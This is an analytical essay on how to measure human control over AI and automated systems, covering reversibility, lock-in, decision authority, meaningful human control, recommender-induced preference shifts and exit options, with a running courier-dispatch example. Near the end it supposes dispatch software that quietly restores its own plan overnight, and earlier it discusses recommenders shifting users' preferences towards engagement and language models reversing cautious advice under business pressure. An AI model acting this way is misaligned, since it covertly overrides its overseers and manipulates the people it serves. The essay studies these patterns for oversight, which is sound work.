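Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with the AI off. Both cost money, and a hospital that is happy with its software may doubt they are worth paying for.

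Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave an answer in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it for a landowner who can develop a tract of wild land now or wait. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn only in the second period whether the land is worth more wild or developed. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods and E for the average over possible futures. The two choices are then worth:

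develop now = B₁(developed) + E[B₂(developed)]

wait = B₁(wild) + E[max{B₂(wild), B₂(developed)}]

An owner who waits can learn which use is better before choosing, so the expected benefit is E[max{B₂(wild), B₂(developed)}]. Analysts often average the uncertain benefits of each use first and then pick the larger average, which gives max{E[B₂(wild)], E[B₂(developed)]}. The option value is the first quantity minus the second. It is never negative, because choosing after learning the benefits is at least as good as committing to the use with the higher average. This holds even if the owner is not averse to risk.

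Suppose our courier company is deciding whether to close its human dispatch desk, which it could never reassemble. Next year it will know how good the software is. There is a 60 per cent chance that relying on software alone will earn £100,000 more than keeping the desk, and a 40 per cent chance that it will earn £100,000 less. Closing the desk today gains £20,000 on average, so an analyst who looked only at that average would close it. If the company waits a year, it can close the desk only if the software turns out to be better, which gains an average of 0.6 × £100,000, or £60,000. The £40,000 difference is the option value, and the company should keep the desk for the extra year if doing so costs less than that.

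This puts a value on one side of Collingridge's dilemma, the loss from acting before anyone knows the harm. Fisher stresses, though, that the option is valuable only because the decision-maker expects to learn by waiting. If the company could find out how good the software is only by closing the desk, keeping it open would waste money, and a trial at one depot would make more sense. Waiting can also mean losing benefits or the chance to act.

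Whether reversibility is worth its cost also depends on whose losses are counted. A hospital pays for its doctors to practice with the AI off, but its patients would suffer most if the software failed and the doctors had forgotten how to work without it. An employer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on reversibility.

### AI lock-in

Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), that AI lock-in is already under way. By this they mean that excessive reliance on AI makes people lose their skills and their capacity to function independently, and leaves whole systems vulnerable when the AI becomes unavailable or compromised. They describe lock-in at the level of individuals, societies and nations, with effects ranging from one person's fading skill to the failure of a country's infrastructure,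 and warn that a service outage or a geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. They want people to prepare at each level before the dependence becomes irreversible.

Kim and colleagues draw attention to removal that nobody chose. If the supplier of a company's dispatch software is cut off overnight, the company can't retrain people first, as it could before a planned withdrawal, and has to rely on the skills they still have. But the paper argues from scenarios, which can show how lock-in might happen but not how far it has gone. Researchers have measured it in colonoscopy, where the evidence is mixed.

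*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a mathematical model with a critical threshold past which dependence is irreversible. The model links a person's capability to how much she delegates, and assumes that learning takes practice and existing capability, while disuse causes forgetting. Someone who has forgotten enough may then be unable to relearn simply by taking the work back. The model was calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, but the threshold follows from its assumptions, so it is a prediction to test. If it is right, the difficulty of reversing the arrangement would jump rather than climb steadily.

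*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and Chugh) uses "lock-in" in another sense, for beliefs that harden as language models learn from people and repeat what they learned back to them. It reports sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions of GPT came out. A drop that lasts while people are still using the system isn't a residual effect, which can be seen only after the system is withdrawn.

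### Irreversible by choice

Governments stopped vaccinating the public against smallpox after they had eradicated the disease, and it has not come back. The residual effect of the vaccination programme is close to 1, so by that measure the programme is almost irreversible. It is also a strong example of control, because governments set a difficult goal, to eradicate the disease permanently, and reached it.

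A binding promise can give a person more control even though she can't undo it. Suppose a gambler asks every casino in her country to refuse her entry for five years. One evening she wants to go in, and she can't. She has lost operational control over that evening but gained control over her savings, which she cares about more. She needs the ban to be irreversible, because one she could cancel at the door would be useless to her.

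Irreversibility can be harmful even when somebody chose it. When a courier company signs a ten-year exclusive contract for dispatch software, it also binds couriers who never agreed to it. People also agree to things without understanding that they are permanent. Even a party that knowingly gives away control has less of it afterwards, as Mayntz and Scharpf believe happened to national governments when they let their economies expand beyond their borders.

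Irreversibility counts as a loss of control when a named party has a goal it could reach if the earlier state were restored, cannot restore it in a tolerable time or at a tolerable cost, and did not use the permanence to secure something it wanted more. Reverse adaptation, in which a party's goals change to fit the system, can hide such a loss, so an investigator should look at the party's goals before the system was introduced as well as its goals now.

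Reversibility does not guarantee control either. An exchange can cancel trades after a crash, but it can't undo what other people did in the meantime because they believed the prices. And if only the courier company can switch off the dispatch software, being able to remove it in an afternoon doesn't help a courier who wants it gone.

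## Goal-setting: who can change what the system pursues?

A courier who wants longer breaks can turn down the next job, but she can't make the dispatch software give any weight to breaks. Somebody chose what it gives weight to. To find out who could change that choice, an investigator has to look at the system's goals on four levels, which at our courier company might look like this:

| Level | Example | Who can change it |
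|---|---|---|
| Purpose: why people run the system | Parcels arrive on time at a tolerable cost | The company's directors |
| Objective: what the software maximises or minimises | Fewest late parcels per pound spent | The software supplier |
| Proxy metric: the measurement that stands in for the objective | Minutes between the job offer and the scan at the door | The operations manager |
| Individual output: a single decision | Offer this parcel to this courier | The courier, by declining |

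Changing the goal at one level does not necessarily change it at the others. If the directors decide that parcels should also arrive undamaged, but the software still receives only times and costs, it will keep choosing the same couriers.

The same split appears when a firm rents a language model to advise its managers. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park (2026) describes three layers of control. The supplier trains the model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm, the firm writes the standing instructions, and employees ask the questions and judge the answers. The firm and its employees can work within the limits set by the supplier's training but can't change them.

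### Formal and real authority

A manager who can overrule every recommendation may still decide very little. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, using a model in which an agent looks for projects on behalf of a principal, such as a manager. They distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, an effective say in the decision.

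At first all the projects look alike to both of them, and at least one would be so harmful that neither would pick blindly. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The agent succeeds with probability *e* and the principal with probability *E*. If the principal succeeds, she chooses the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If she fails, she does best to approve the agent's proposal unread, because it may suit her and a guess of her own could be a disaster. The agent then has real authority, although she could still say no. Her expected payoff is:

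*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − cost of checking

Here *B* is what her favourite project is worth to her, and *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite.

Suppose a depot manager approves delivery plans that a program recommends. The right plan is worth £100 to her and a wrong one is worth nothing. The program offers a plan 90 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of its plans are the ones she would have chosen. If she investigates a share *E* of decisions fully enough to find the right plan herself, checking costs an average of £70 × *E*² per decision, so each extra check costs more than the last. Raising *E* slightly adds value at a rate of (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) × £100, or £28, per unit of *E*, and adds cost at a rate of £140 × *E*. The two rates are equal when *E* is 0.2, so she should fully investigate one decision in five. She then earns an average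 of £74.80 per decision, compared with £72 if she never checked and £30 if she always did.

Out of 1,000 decisions, she makes 200 using her own knowledge, approves the program's plan unread in 720, and has no plan to approve in the other 80. The program recommends 180 plans that she would reject if she understood them, and she catches 36 of these. The effort of checking more plans would outweigh the benefit, so she isn't being lazy or gullible when she approves plans unread.

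If the company puts her in charge of ten such depots, and the cost depends on the total checking she does, her best *E* falls to 0.02 per depot. She now catches about four of each depot's 180 unsuitable plans. She has formal authority over ten times as many decisions, but has lost most of her real authority over each depot. Aghion and Tirole show that urgency has a similar effect, because a principal who loses money while she investigates stops sooner.

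Their model also gives a reason to accept some loss of control. Subordinates who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, so a boss can gain by interfering less. This benefit is probably smaller with software, since a dispatch program searches just as thoroughly no matter how often the manager rejects its plans.

A program also has no career or comfort of its own to protect, so any mismatch between what it pursues and what the manager wants must have another source. If the supplier tuned the program to save on computing costs, the supplier has gained real authority over the depot's plans. If the mismatch comes from a programming error, the manager has lost real authority and nobody has gained it.

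### Measuring authority

Aghion and Tirole say that measuring real authority is the key issue in testing their theory, but they only suggest ways to do it. Researchers could use questionnaires, look at who benefits from decisions, find out whom people in the organisation court, or count how often superiors overrule subordinates. They warn that the count needs correcting, because an agent who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. The count would need the same correction for a program that its designers have tuned to recommend only what managers usually accept.

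Nearly three decades later, *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) found no validated measure of how a firm divides decision authority between people and AI. The review selected 120 papers from 6,096 records, and only 14 dealt with the question. Existing instruments measure how much autonomy workers feel they have or how much a firm delegates to technology, but not who has the right to decide what. The review searched a single database and ranked papers partly by citation count, so it could have missed a little-known instrument.

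Espinal Maya proposes a 36-item index to fill the gap. It covers, for example, whether AI recommendations go to the worker or to her supervisor, whether the firm has a procedure for disagreements between worker and AI, and whether workers have a say in which tasks the AI does. Nobody has yet tested the index in the field. A firm could also score well even if its managers approve everything without reading it.

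*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a stricter standard for approval. The person approving must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and have real power to override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise the approval may be a formality, and the person may take the blame for results they could not control. Our depot manager formally meets this standard, but in most cases she fails it in practice because she doesn't have the time.

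### The intervention test

A more direct test is to change what one party wants, keep everyone else's wants the same, and see whether the system's behavior changes in the direction that party wanted. If it does, the party holds a goal. The direction matters because a party with mere influence also changes what the system does.

Suppose researchers pick ten of a company's twenty depots at random and have their managers ask for work to be shared more evenly among couriers. A month later, work is more even at seven of those ten depots and at two of the other ten. The managers' request made the difference at about half the depots (7/10 − 2/10). The other ten are needed for comparison because work might have become more even anyway, for instance after a quiet month. Researchers can rarely change what people want, so they change what people ask for. This tests whether people's instructions work,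 but not whether they would dare to give them.

Park in effect ran an intervention test on rented language models. Each of 20 business dilemmas offered a cautious option and a more profitable one. In one, contamination at a food plant was below the legal limit but rising, and the firm could halt production or continue while monitoring the contamination. Park ran each dilemma 50 times in neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: demands for shareholder returns, looming bankruptcy and competition from rivals. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the cautious option in the neutral version chose the more profitable one in most of the runs under pressure.

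Meta's Llama 3.1 reversed in 20 of 30 cases before the training that teaches it to follow instructions and respect its maker's values, and in 5 of 57 cases afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reversed in 15 of 60 cases and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. Training also changed how Llama ranked five groups affected by a decision. In Park's tests, it ranked shareholders first in 69 per cent of runs before training and 28 per cent afterwards, while the share of runs in which it ranked customers first rose from 8 to 42 per cent.

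The results support the claim that suppliers control part of the objective, but the drop in Llama's reversals exaggerates the change. In the cases that counted, the untrained model had chosen the cautious option only 58 per cent of the time, so a small nudge was enough to reverse its choice. The wording also described the firm's circumstances without saying that the firm had decided to put savings first, and a model might respond differently to a plain instruction. A firm that can't change the advice can still ignore it, at least when its managers have time to think. The model's resistance to change may also benefit people who eat the plant's food, so a firm's failure in this test can mean that the supplier is protecting someone else's goal.

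Outside an experiment, an investigator has to rely on records. The investigator first establishes who can edit the objective, using the contract and the software's access permissions, and who has actually edited it. The next step is to find out who can veto an output, whether they can do so before it takes effect, and what they lose by doing so. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can stop the project later, but at a loss. A sensible principal then tolerates any mistake that does less harm than stopping the project would.

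The investigator also needs to know how long a requested change takes and whether it comes in time for the decision it is meant to affect. A depot has no control over its Christmas deliveries if its supplier takes five months to change a setting. The investigator should also check the system's logs to see whether its behaviour changed. A manager might move a slider from "speed" to "fairness" and see a new label on her screen while the same couriers keep getting the best jobs. The record should also include refused requests and interviews with people who never asked because they expected a refusal.

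### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers and engineers have developed a related test called "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. It still has no universally accepted definition, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The most influential account, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), sets two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have.

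*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) defines tracking as a counterfactual relation in which a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. This is very close to the intervention test, with reasons in place of wants. A system can track a person's immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track her more distant ones. For example, a voter's feed may respond within seconds to what she lingers over but never to her wish for a fair picture of the candidates.

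Unlike the intervention test, the tracing condition requires that someone at the company or the supplier understand the software well enough to expect its effects. Suppose the depot manager gives punctuality more weight. Deliveries speed up as she wanted, but the software also stops offering work to couriers in hilly districts. She passes the intervention test for punctuality, but the system fails the tracing condition if nobody could have foreseen the effect on those couriers.

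Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the conditions usable by deriving four properties that engineers can design for:

- People have defined the morally sensitive situations in which the system may operate, and it stays within them.
- The people and the AI have compatible representations of the situation and of each other.
- Each person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
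- The AI's actions link explicitly to the actions of people who know they are responsible.

These are useful to a designer, but they don't produce a score. They also leave open whose reasons count, a question Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues raise themselves. For example, a car that tracks its driver's reasons for hurrying may fail to track a pedestrian's reasons.

Most attempts at measurement come from driving. *CARE Drive* (2026) tests whether the driving decisions of AI models that process images and text respond systematically to explicit human reasons. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study that applied both conditions in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. Interviews can show whether drivers believe the car follows their reasons, but those beliefs may be wrong. *Linking Behaviour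 and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) therefore combines questionnaires with measurements of behaviour, and compares two ways for a driver and an automated system to share the steering.

### When the system shapes what people want

All these tests take people's wants as given, so they can miss Winner's reverse adaptation. A feed might respond promptly to whatever a user wants this week, yet over a year move her towards wanting what is cheapest to supply.

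In 1974 the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. A party can win an open dispute, keep an issue from coming up for decision (a form of agenda control), or shape what others want so that they have no grievance to raise. An observer who looks for conflict will find none in the third case and may conclude that everyone is content.

Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, did not pass one until 1962. The company hardly needed to argue against it. Lukes reasoned that people would presumably rather not be poisoned, so the silence of Gary's residents was poor evidence that they consented.

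Critics of Lukes ask who is entitled to say what people would otherwise have wanted. It is fairly obvious that people would not want poisoned air, but much less obvious which videos they would otherwise have liked. An investigator who declares, without evidence, that users' wants aren't really their own can claim to find a loss of control anywhere.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem precisely enough to compute. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes click more. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to move users towards those preferences. Standard engagement figures won't reveal this, since a system that completely overwrote its users' preferences would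 score well as long as they stayed engaged.

They propose to predict the shift before anyone deploys the system, by training a model of users on past interactions, and then to compare it with a baseline of "safe" preferences. The distance between the two is:

*D* = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(actual) − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(safe)]

Here *x*ₜ is the item the user picks at time *t*, *u*ₜ represents her preferences at that time, and their product is how much she values the item. If she now values a video at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.2 with her safe preferences, picking it adds 0.7 to the distance.

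Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-run engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and one that optimised only for the next choice did so less. By their measure, the long-run recommender was 35 per cent worse than the short-term one, which was 40 per cent worse than a recommender penalised for shifting preferences. The simulation shows that the incentive can produce such shifts and that the measure can detect them, but not how large they are among real people, whose preferences may be harder to change.

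The measure counts only items that the user picks, so it can miss changes in her taste. If she loses her taste for jazz because the recommender never offers her any, the distance may not change.

The measurement also depends on the baseline. The simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences, which Carroll and colleagues call very crude because it makes all change suspect, even the change that comes with growing up. It also assumes that those initial preferences were the user's own, but a teenager who has used recommenders since childhood has no earlier preferences to compare against.

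Their other candidate is the "natural" shift, meaning how her preferences would have changed with a recommender that picked items at random. This allows for ordinary change, but random selection would also influence her. It would show her many things that no friend, librarian or editor would have chosen, and she might well develop odd tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so their method will sometimes penalise a harmless system.

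Researchers could instead compare users with similar people who never had the system. This avoids having to imagine how users would have lived without it, but if the system is widespread, such people are hard to find, as they are when measuring the residual effect.

Another option is to tell the user how her preferences changed and ask whether she endorses the result. This respects her judgement, but the system may have shaped that judgement too. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* discusses a view that avoids this problem by requiring a system to track the reasons people ought to act on, regardless of what actually motivates them. But somebody then has to decide what those reasons are, and whoever decides gains a good deal of control over everyone else.

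No baseline is reliable enough on its own, so a finding that a system has shaped its users' goals is much stronger if several baselines agree. The direction of the shift is also evidence. People who are only learning should sometimes become harder to please, as wine drinkers do. If users' preferences repeatedly move towards whatever earns the operator most, and the preferences of similar people without the system do not, learning is a less likely explanation. The operator has then gained some control over what users want, even if they can still get it from the system.

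## Alternatives: can people do without the system?

A courier who can't change the dispatch software's goals may still be able to work for someone else. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whom an organisation serves badly can complain and press for changes, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit.

Exit can help even the people who stay, because a company that fears losing its couriers has a reason to listen to them. But exit can also weaken voice if the people who complain most are the first to leave. If ten of a company's hundred couriers make most of the complaints and can also find other work most easily, their departure would end most of the complaints and still leave the company with ninety couriers. Hirschman thought this could suit an organisation with little competition. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes,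 he wrote that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to create "some limited opportunities for exit" for their most uncomfortable critics. A few departures are therefore poor evidence that everyone else could leave too.

### Power that nobody uses

A lack of alternatives can matter even when nobody is mistreated. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, which means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one.

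Pettit arrives at this definition through two others. Thomas Hobbes held that a choice is unfree only if something blocks the option a person prefers. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison, so Berlin required every door to be open, including the doors a person has no wish to use. Pettit also requires that no doorkeeper be able to shut a door whenever he likes. A doorkeeper who lets everybody through still has what Pettit calls standby control, because people get through only as long as he allows it.

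Suppose a company can drop a courier at any time without giving a reason, but in five years it has never done so. In Isaiah Berlin's metaphor for freedom, all the doors are open to her, but the company can still close one. The company's record of dismissals wouldn't reveal this power, so an investigator would have to read the contract. The investigator should also find out what other work the courier could get. If she could earn as much elsewhere next week, the threat of being dropped would give the company little hold over her.

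*Does a Mugger Dominate?* criticises an earlier definition of Pettit's, in which one person dominates another by being able to interfere arbitrarily in some of her choices. The article argues that this is either far too broad or amounts to defining unfreedom as interference. Any strong stranger in an alley could rob the courier, but it would be odd to say that they all dominate her. One way to narrow the definition is to ask what the powerful party would lose by using its power, since the stranger risks prison while the company may risk nothing.

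### Why counting options fails

The simplest way to measure someone's alternatives is to count them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed which assumptions lead to counting. They proposed three axioms for ranking sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer:

- A set with only one option offers the same freedom as any other set with only one option.
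- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- If the same new option is added to two sets, the ranking of the two sets stays the same. It also stays the same if an option they share is taken away from both.

The only ranking that satisfies all three is the one in which set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B* exactly when *A* has at least as many options as *B*.

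*Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) gives an example that shows how the proof works and what is wrong with the result. By the first axiom, someone who can travel only in a blue car is as free as someone who can travel only by train. By the third axiom, they are still equally free if each also gets a red car, although the first can then choose only the colour of her car, while the second can choose between a car and a train. Repeating such swaps shows that any two sets of options of the same size offer equal freedom, and by the second axiom, larger sets then offer more freedom than smaller ones.

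Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting "naive". Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traced the problem mainly to the first axiom. He weakened the other two until they required only that an extra option never reduces freedom and that adding the same option to two sets never reverses their ranking. Every remaining rule still counted options, though some stopped counting at a cap. Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom, pointing out that a person who must hop home on one leg is less free than a person who must walk.

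A courier who can choose among ten apps with the same pay and the same rules for dropping couriers has ten options, but hardly more freedom than with one. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed grouping similar options and counting the groups, which would reduce her ten apps to one. Bervoets and Gravel object that this method ignores degrees of similarity. Their own rule compares sets of options only by the two most dissimilar options in each. In their example, a choice between walking and taking a train counts as no less diverse than a choice among walking, cycling, driving and taking a train, which they admit is counterintuitive. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, tried several ways of making a ranking sensitive to diversity without using anybody's preferences, and found that each led to an impossibility result.

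A more promising approach, which Foster describes, uses preferences but allows for several that a person might have. In this approach, one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every one of those preferences. Suppose a courier might want either flexible or regular hours. One town has ten identical apps with flexible hours. Another has one of these apps and a warehouse with fixed shifts. The second town is as good for her as the first if she wants flexible hours and better if she wants regular ones, so it gives her more freedom even though it has fewer options.

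This method can't rank two sets when each is better under a different preference. Someone also has to decide which preferences to include. These should include the ones the courier had before she joined the app, in case her preferences have since changed to fit it.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

Individual exit means leaving a system while others stay. Collective exit means everyone leaving together. People can want one and not the other.

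Suppose all 101 pupils in a school year use the same social app. Each enjoys it a little but loses sleep and study time, and on balance would be £20 a month better off if the app did not exist. A pupil who leaves while the other 100 stay gets her sleep back, but she misses invitations and conversations worth £50 a month to her. If everyone left, the pupils would make their plans some other way and nobody would miss anything. Taking a world without the app as zero, the gains from leaving are:

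leaving alone = −£50 − (−£20) = −£30

leaving together = £0 − (−£20) = £20

Each pupil would therefore pay up to £30 a month to stay while the others stay, and up to £20 a month for everyone to leave. If a researcher asked pupils only about leaving on their own, the app would seem to be worth £3,030 a month to them in total, but closing it would make them £2,020 a month better off. A valuation experiment has looked for this pattern among TikTok users.

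The example also shows how many pupils would have to act together. Suppose the cost of being off the app is 50p for each other pupil still on it, while the cost of using it stays at £20. A pupil is then better off without the app once fewer than 40 others use it. If ten friends leave together, each of them will soon want to go back, but if 61 leave, the rest will want to follow. A promise among friends therefore isn't enough, though a rule for the whole school might be.

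The pupils in this example all want the same thing, but in a real school some would love the app and would lose it in a collective exit. An investigator who finds that most users want everyone to leave can conclude that those users lack an alternative they would value, but not that closing the system would give everybody more control.

Trading firms that each pay to be slightly faster than their rivals may be in the same position as the pupils, if they would all prefer that everyone traded more slowly. Sometimes leaving is easier for one person than for many at once. One courier can easily move to a rival company, but if a thousand apply in the same week, the rival will probably turn most of them away.

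### Measuring alternatives

Economists have several ways to measure how easily people can leave. The most direct is the **switching cost**, which is everything a party spends or gives up to move. For a courier, it might include the customer rating she has built up and two weeks of low earnings while she builds another. But the switching cost doesn't show whether the place she moves to is any better, since it could be close to zero even if she were choosing among ten identical apps.

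Researchers can also find the **payment demanded for leaving** by offering people money to give up a system for a month and recording the smallest sum they accept. A large sum may mean that a person loves the system or that she is trapped in it, like the pupils who would demand £30 to leave an app they wish did not exist. Researchers can help tell these cases apart by also asking how much people would value everyone leaving together. The sum also depends on wealth, since a person desperate for cash may accept £5 to give up a system she badly needs.

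For work, economists use the **responsiveness of supply to pay**, the percentage change in the hours people work for a company divided by the percentage change in what it pays them. If a company cuts pay by 10 per cent and its couriers work 2 per cent fewer hours, the figure is 0.2. Labour economists have estimated this figure for online platforms, and a low one suggests that workers have no better alternative. However, couriers may stay because they like the work, or work longer to make up for the lost income. They may also respond differently to other changes, such as a new rule about who gets dropped.

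**Concentration** measures how far a few companies dominate a market. The usual index adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in per cent, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Workers can lack alternatives even when the score is low. If all ten companies rent the same software to decide which couriers to drop, a courier dropped by one may be unable to work for the other nine. A monopoly in courier apps, meanwhile, may have little power over people who could easily drive a bus instead.

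The **quality of the fallback** is how well a party would do with the best option outside the system, divided by how well she does inside it. If a courier earns £12 an hour through the app and could earn £9 elsewhere, the ratio for her pay is 0.75. This comes closest to measuring whether she can do without the system, but it is hard to observe. Couriers who have already left probably had better options than those who stayed, so their earnings overstate what the rest could earn, and the outside jobs may run out if many people need them at once. Pay may also be the wrong thing to compare. If the courier wanted regular hours before she joined the app, a £9 job with fixed shifts might suit her better than the app.

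### People who never chose the system

These measures mostly assume that a person uses a system and could stop. But a job applicant scored by a hiring program doesn't use the program and never chose it. She can avoid it by not applying, but then she won't get the job. A useful alternative for her would be another way to get a decision, such as a human reviewer, an appeal or a similar employer that doesn't use the program.

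*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that research on human oversight tends to neglect the people whom decisions affect. Researchers usually study whether the judge, doctor or recruiter who uses a system still exercises good judgement. Ji thinks they should also study whether the person subject to that judgement can understand, question and reshape it. Others may have settled the terms of a decision before that person hears of it, for example by turning her merit into a score. Telling a rejected applicant what she could change to be accepted helps her meet the criteria, but someone else has still set them.

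Ji's main argument is about people who do appear to choose. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that change a person, are hard to undo and leave the person aware of the life they did not choose. In "drifting", by contrast, a person makes a commitment through small steps without noticing. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. In one example, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the junior jobs that the degree used to lead to.

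Ji writes that this illusion "can arise amid abundant options", so offering the student more courses would not necessarily help. It is likely to do the most harm to people with few other sources of advice. A student with well-informed parents and teachers can treat a program's career advice as one opinion among several, but a student without them may have no other guidance and may not be able to recover from a mistake. Ji wants institutions to record the assumptions behind such advice and to help people return to paths it steered them away from.

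The argument is a useful warning against treating many options as proof of control. But Ji does not measure how often the illusion occurs, and accepts that families, schools and markets have always shaped what people aspire to. To show that AI advice narrows people's choices, researchers would need a comparison. They could ask students which careers they would seriously consider, randomly assign them to an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser, and ask again a year later.

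### Frankfurt's hidden intervener

A famous thought experiment seems to show that alternatives matter less than this. Many philosophers have accepted the principle of alternative possibilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes as the view that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that the principle is false.

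In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will step in only if it isn't what Black wants. He might then use a threat, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. *Responsibility and Control* (Fischer, 1982) gives a version in which Black is a surgeon who has put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones leans towards voting for Jimmy Carter, a computer will make him vote for Ronald Reagan, but Jones votes for Reagan unprompted.

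Jones could not have done otherwise, but this played no part in his decision, and events went exactly as they would have without Black. Frankfurt concludes that it would be unreasonable to excuse Jones, so a person can be responsible without having an alternative. On his account, a lack of alternatives excuses someone only if it is the sole reason he acted as he did.

Defenders of the principle have looked for an alternative that Jones still has. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the "flicker of freedom" response, which holds that Black's device must react to an early sign that Jones is about to decide differently, and that it is up to Jones whether he gives that sign. Peter van Inwagen argued that a vote caused by the computer would have been a different event from the vote Jones actually cast, so he could have avoided that particular vote.

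Fischer replies to van Inwagen that control requires Jones to be able to act differently as a result of his own reasoning, and that the mere possibility of something different happening is not enough. If Jones's reasoning had led him to choose Carter, the computer would have overruled it. The same reply seems to work against the flicker. Fischer therefore allows that Jones may be responsible for his vote even though he did not control it.

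The intervention test leads to the same conclusion about control. If Jones's preference changes to Carter while Black's stays the same, the vote still goes to Reagan. If Black's preference changes to Carter and he resets the computer, the vote goes to Carter whatever Jones wants. Black therefore holds the goal, even though he never had to act. In Pettit's terms, he has standby control. Frankfurt's case is a good argument that responsibility doesn't require alternatives, but it doesn't undermine the connection between alternatives and control.

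Suppose a depot manager can edit the delivery plan, but the software quietly restores its own version overnight. She has agreed with every plan so far and has never tried to edit one, so her record is identical to that of a manager whose edits work. She would say she was in charge if asked. To find out whether she is, an auditor would have to get her to change a plan and check what the couriers received the next morning. She may still deserve blame for a cruel plan that she approved willingly, so her signature can be evidence that she is responsible even if she has no control over the plan.

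### Mains electricity

Few households can do without mains electricity. Some could buy solar panels and batteries or run a generator, but many have neither the money nor the space. By most of the measures above, households are badly trapped, yet few would say the electricity company controls them.

Households depend on their electricity company, but this gives it limited control over them, partly because it doesn't decide what they do with the current. The supply is the same whether they use it to cook, read or play music. A social media feed, by contrast, selects what its user sees. Where laws and regulators limit a supplier's prices and its right to disconnect people, it also can't use its customers' dependence however it likes. Customers who can't leave can still vote for politicians who will change the rules, which is a form of voice.

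Without those limits, the same dependence would be much more dangerous, because a company that could cut off any home without giving a reason could block almost everything its customers did in the evening. Some customers have already been closer to that position than others, such as the poor British households that utilities required to pay high deposits and use prepayment meters. Their wealthier neighbours depended on the same wires but could more easily meet the company's terms.

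A household that depends on electricity can also lose control when nobody has power over it. If a storm brings down the power lines, a family can't cook the dinner it had planned. Pettit would call this a loss of capacity and not domination, because no other person's will is involved. It is still a loss of control as defined here, and a camping stove would have prevented it by letting the family cook without electricity.

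## Measures of influence and decisive power

Control depends on reversibility, goal-setting ability and alternatives. Social scientists have also tried to measure two more immediate aspects of control: how much one party changes what another does, and which groups can settle a decision.

### One person and one system

Suppose, as Robert Dahl did in *The Concept of Power* (1957), that a man stands on a street corner and commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes the traffic turn when most of it would have gone straight on does have power over the drivers. Dahl, a political scientist, therefore measured power by subtraction:

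*M* = P(B does *x* if A acts) − P(B does *x* if A does not act)

In one of Dahl's examples, a student called Jones has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.98. A value of 0 means that A's act makes no difference to what B does. The value is negative if B tends to do the opposite, like a boy who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay at home and mow the lawn.

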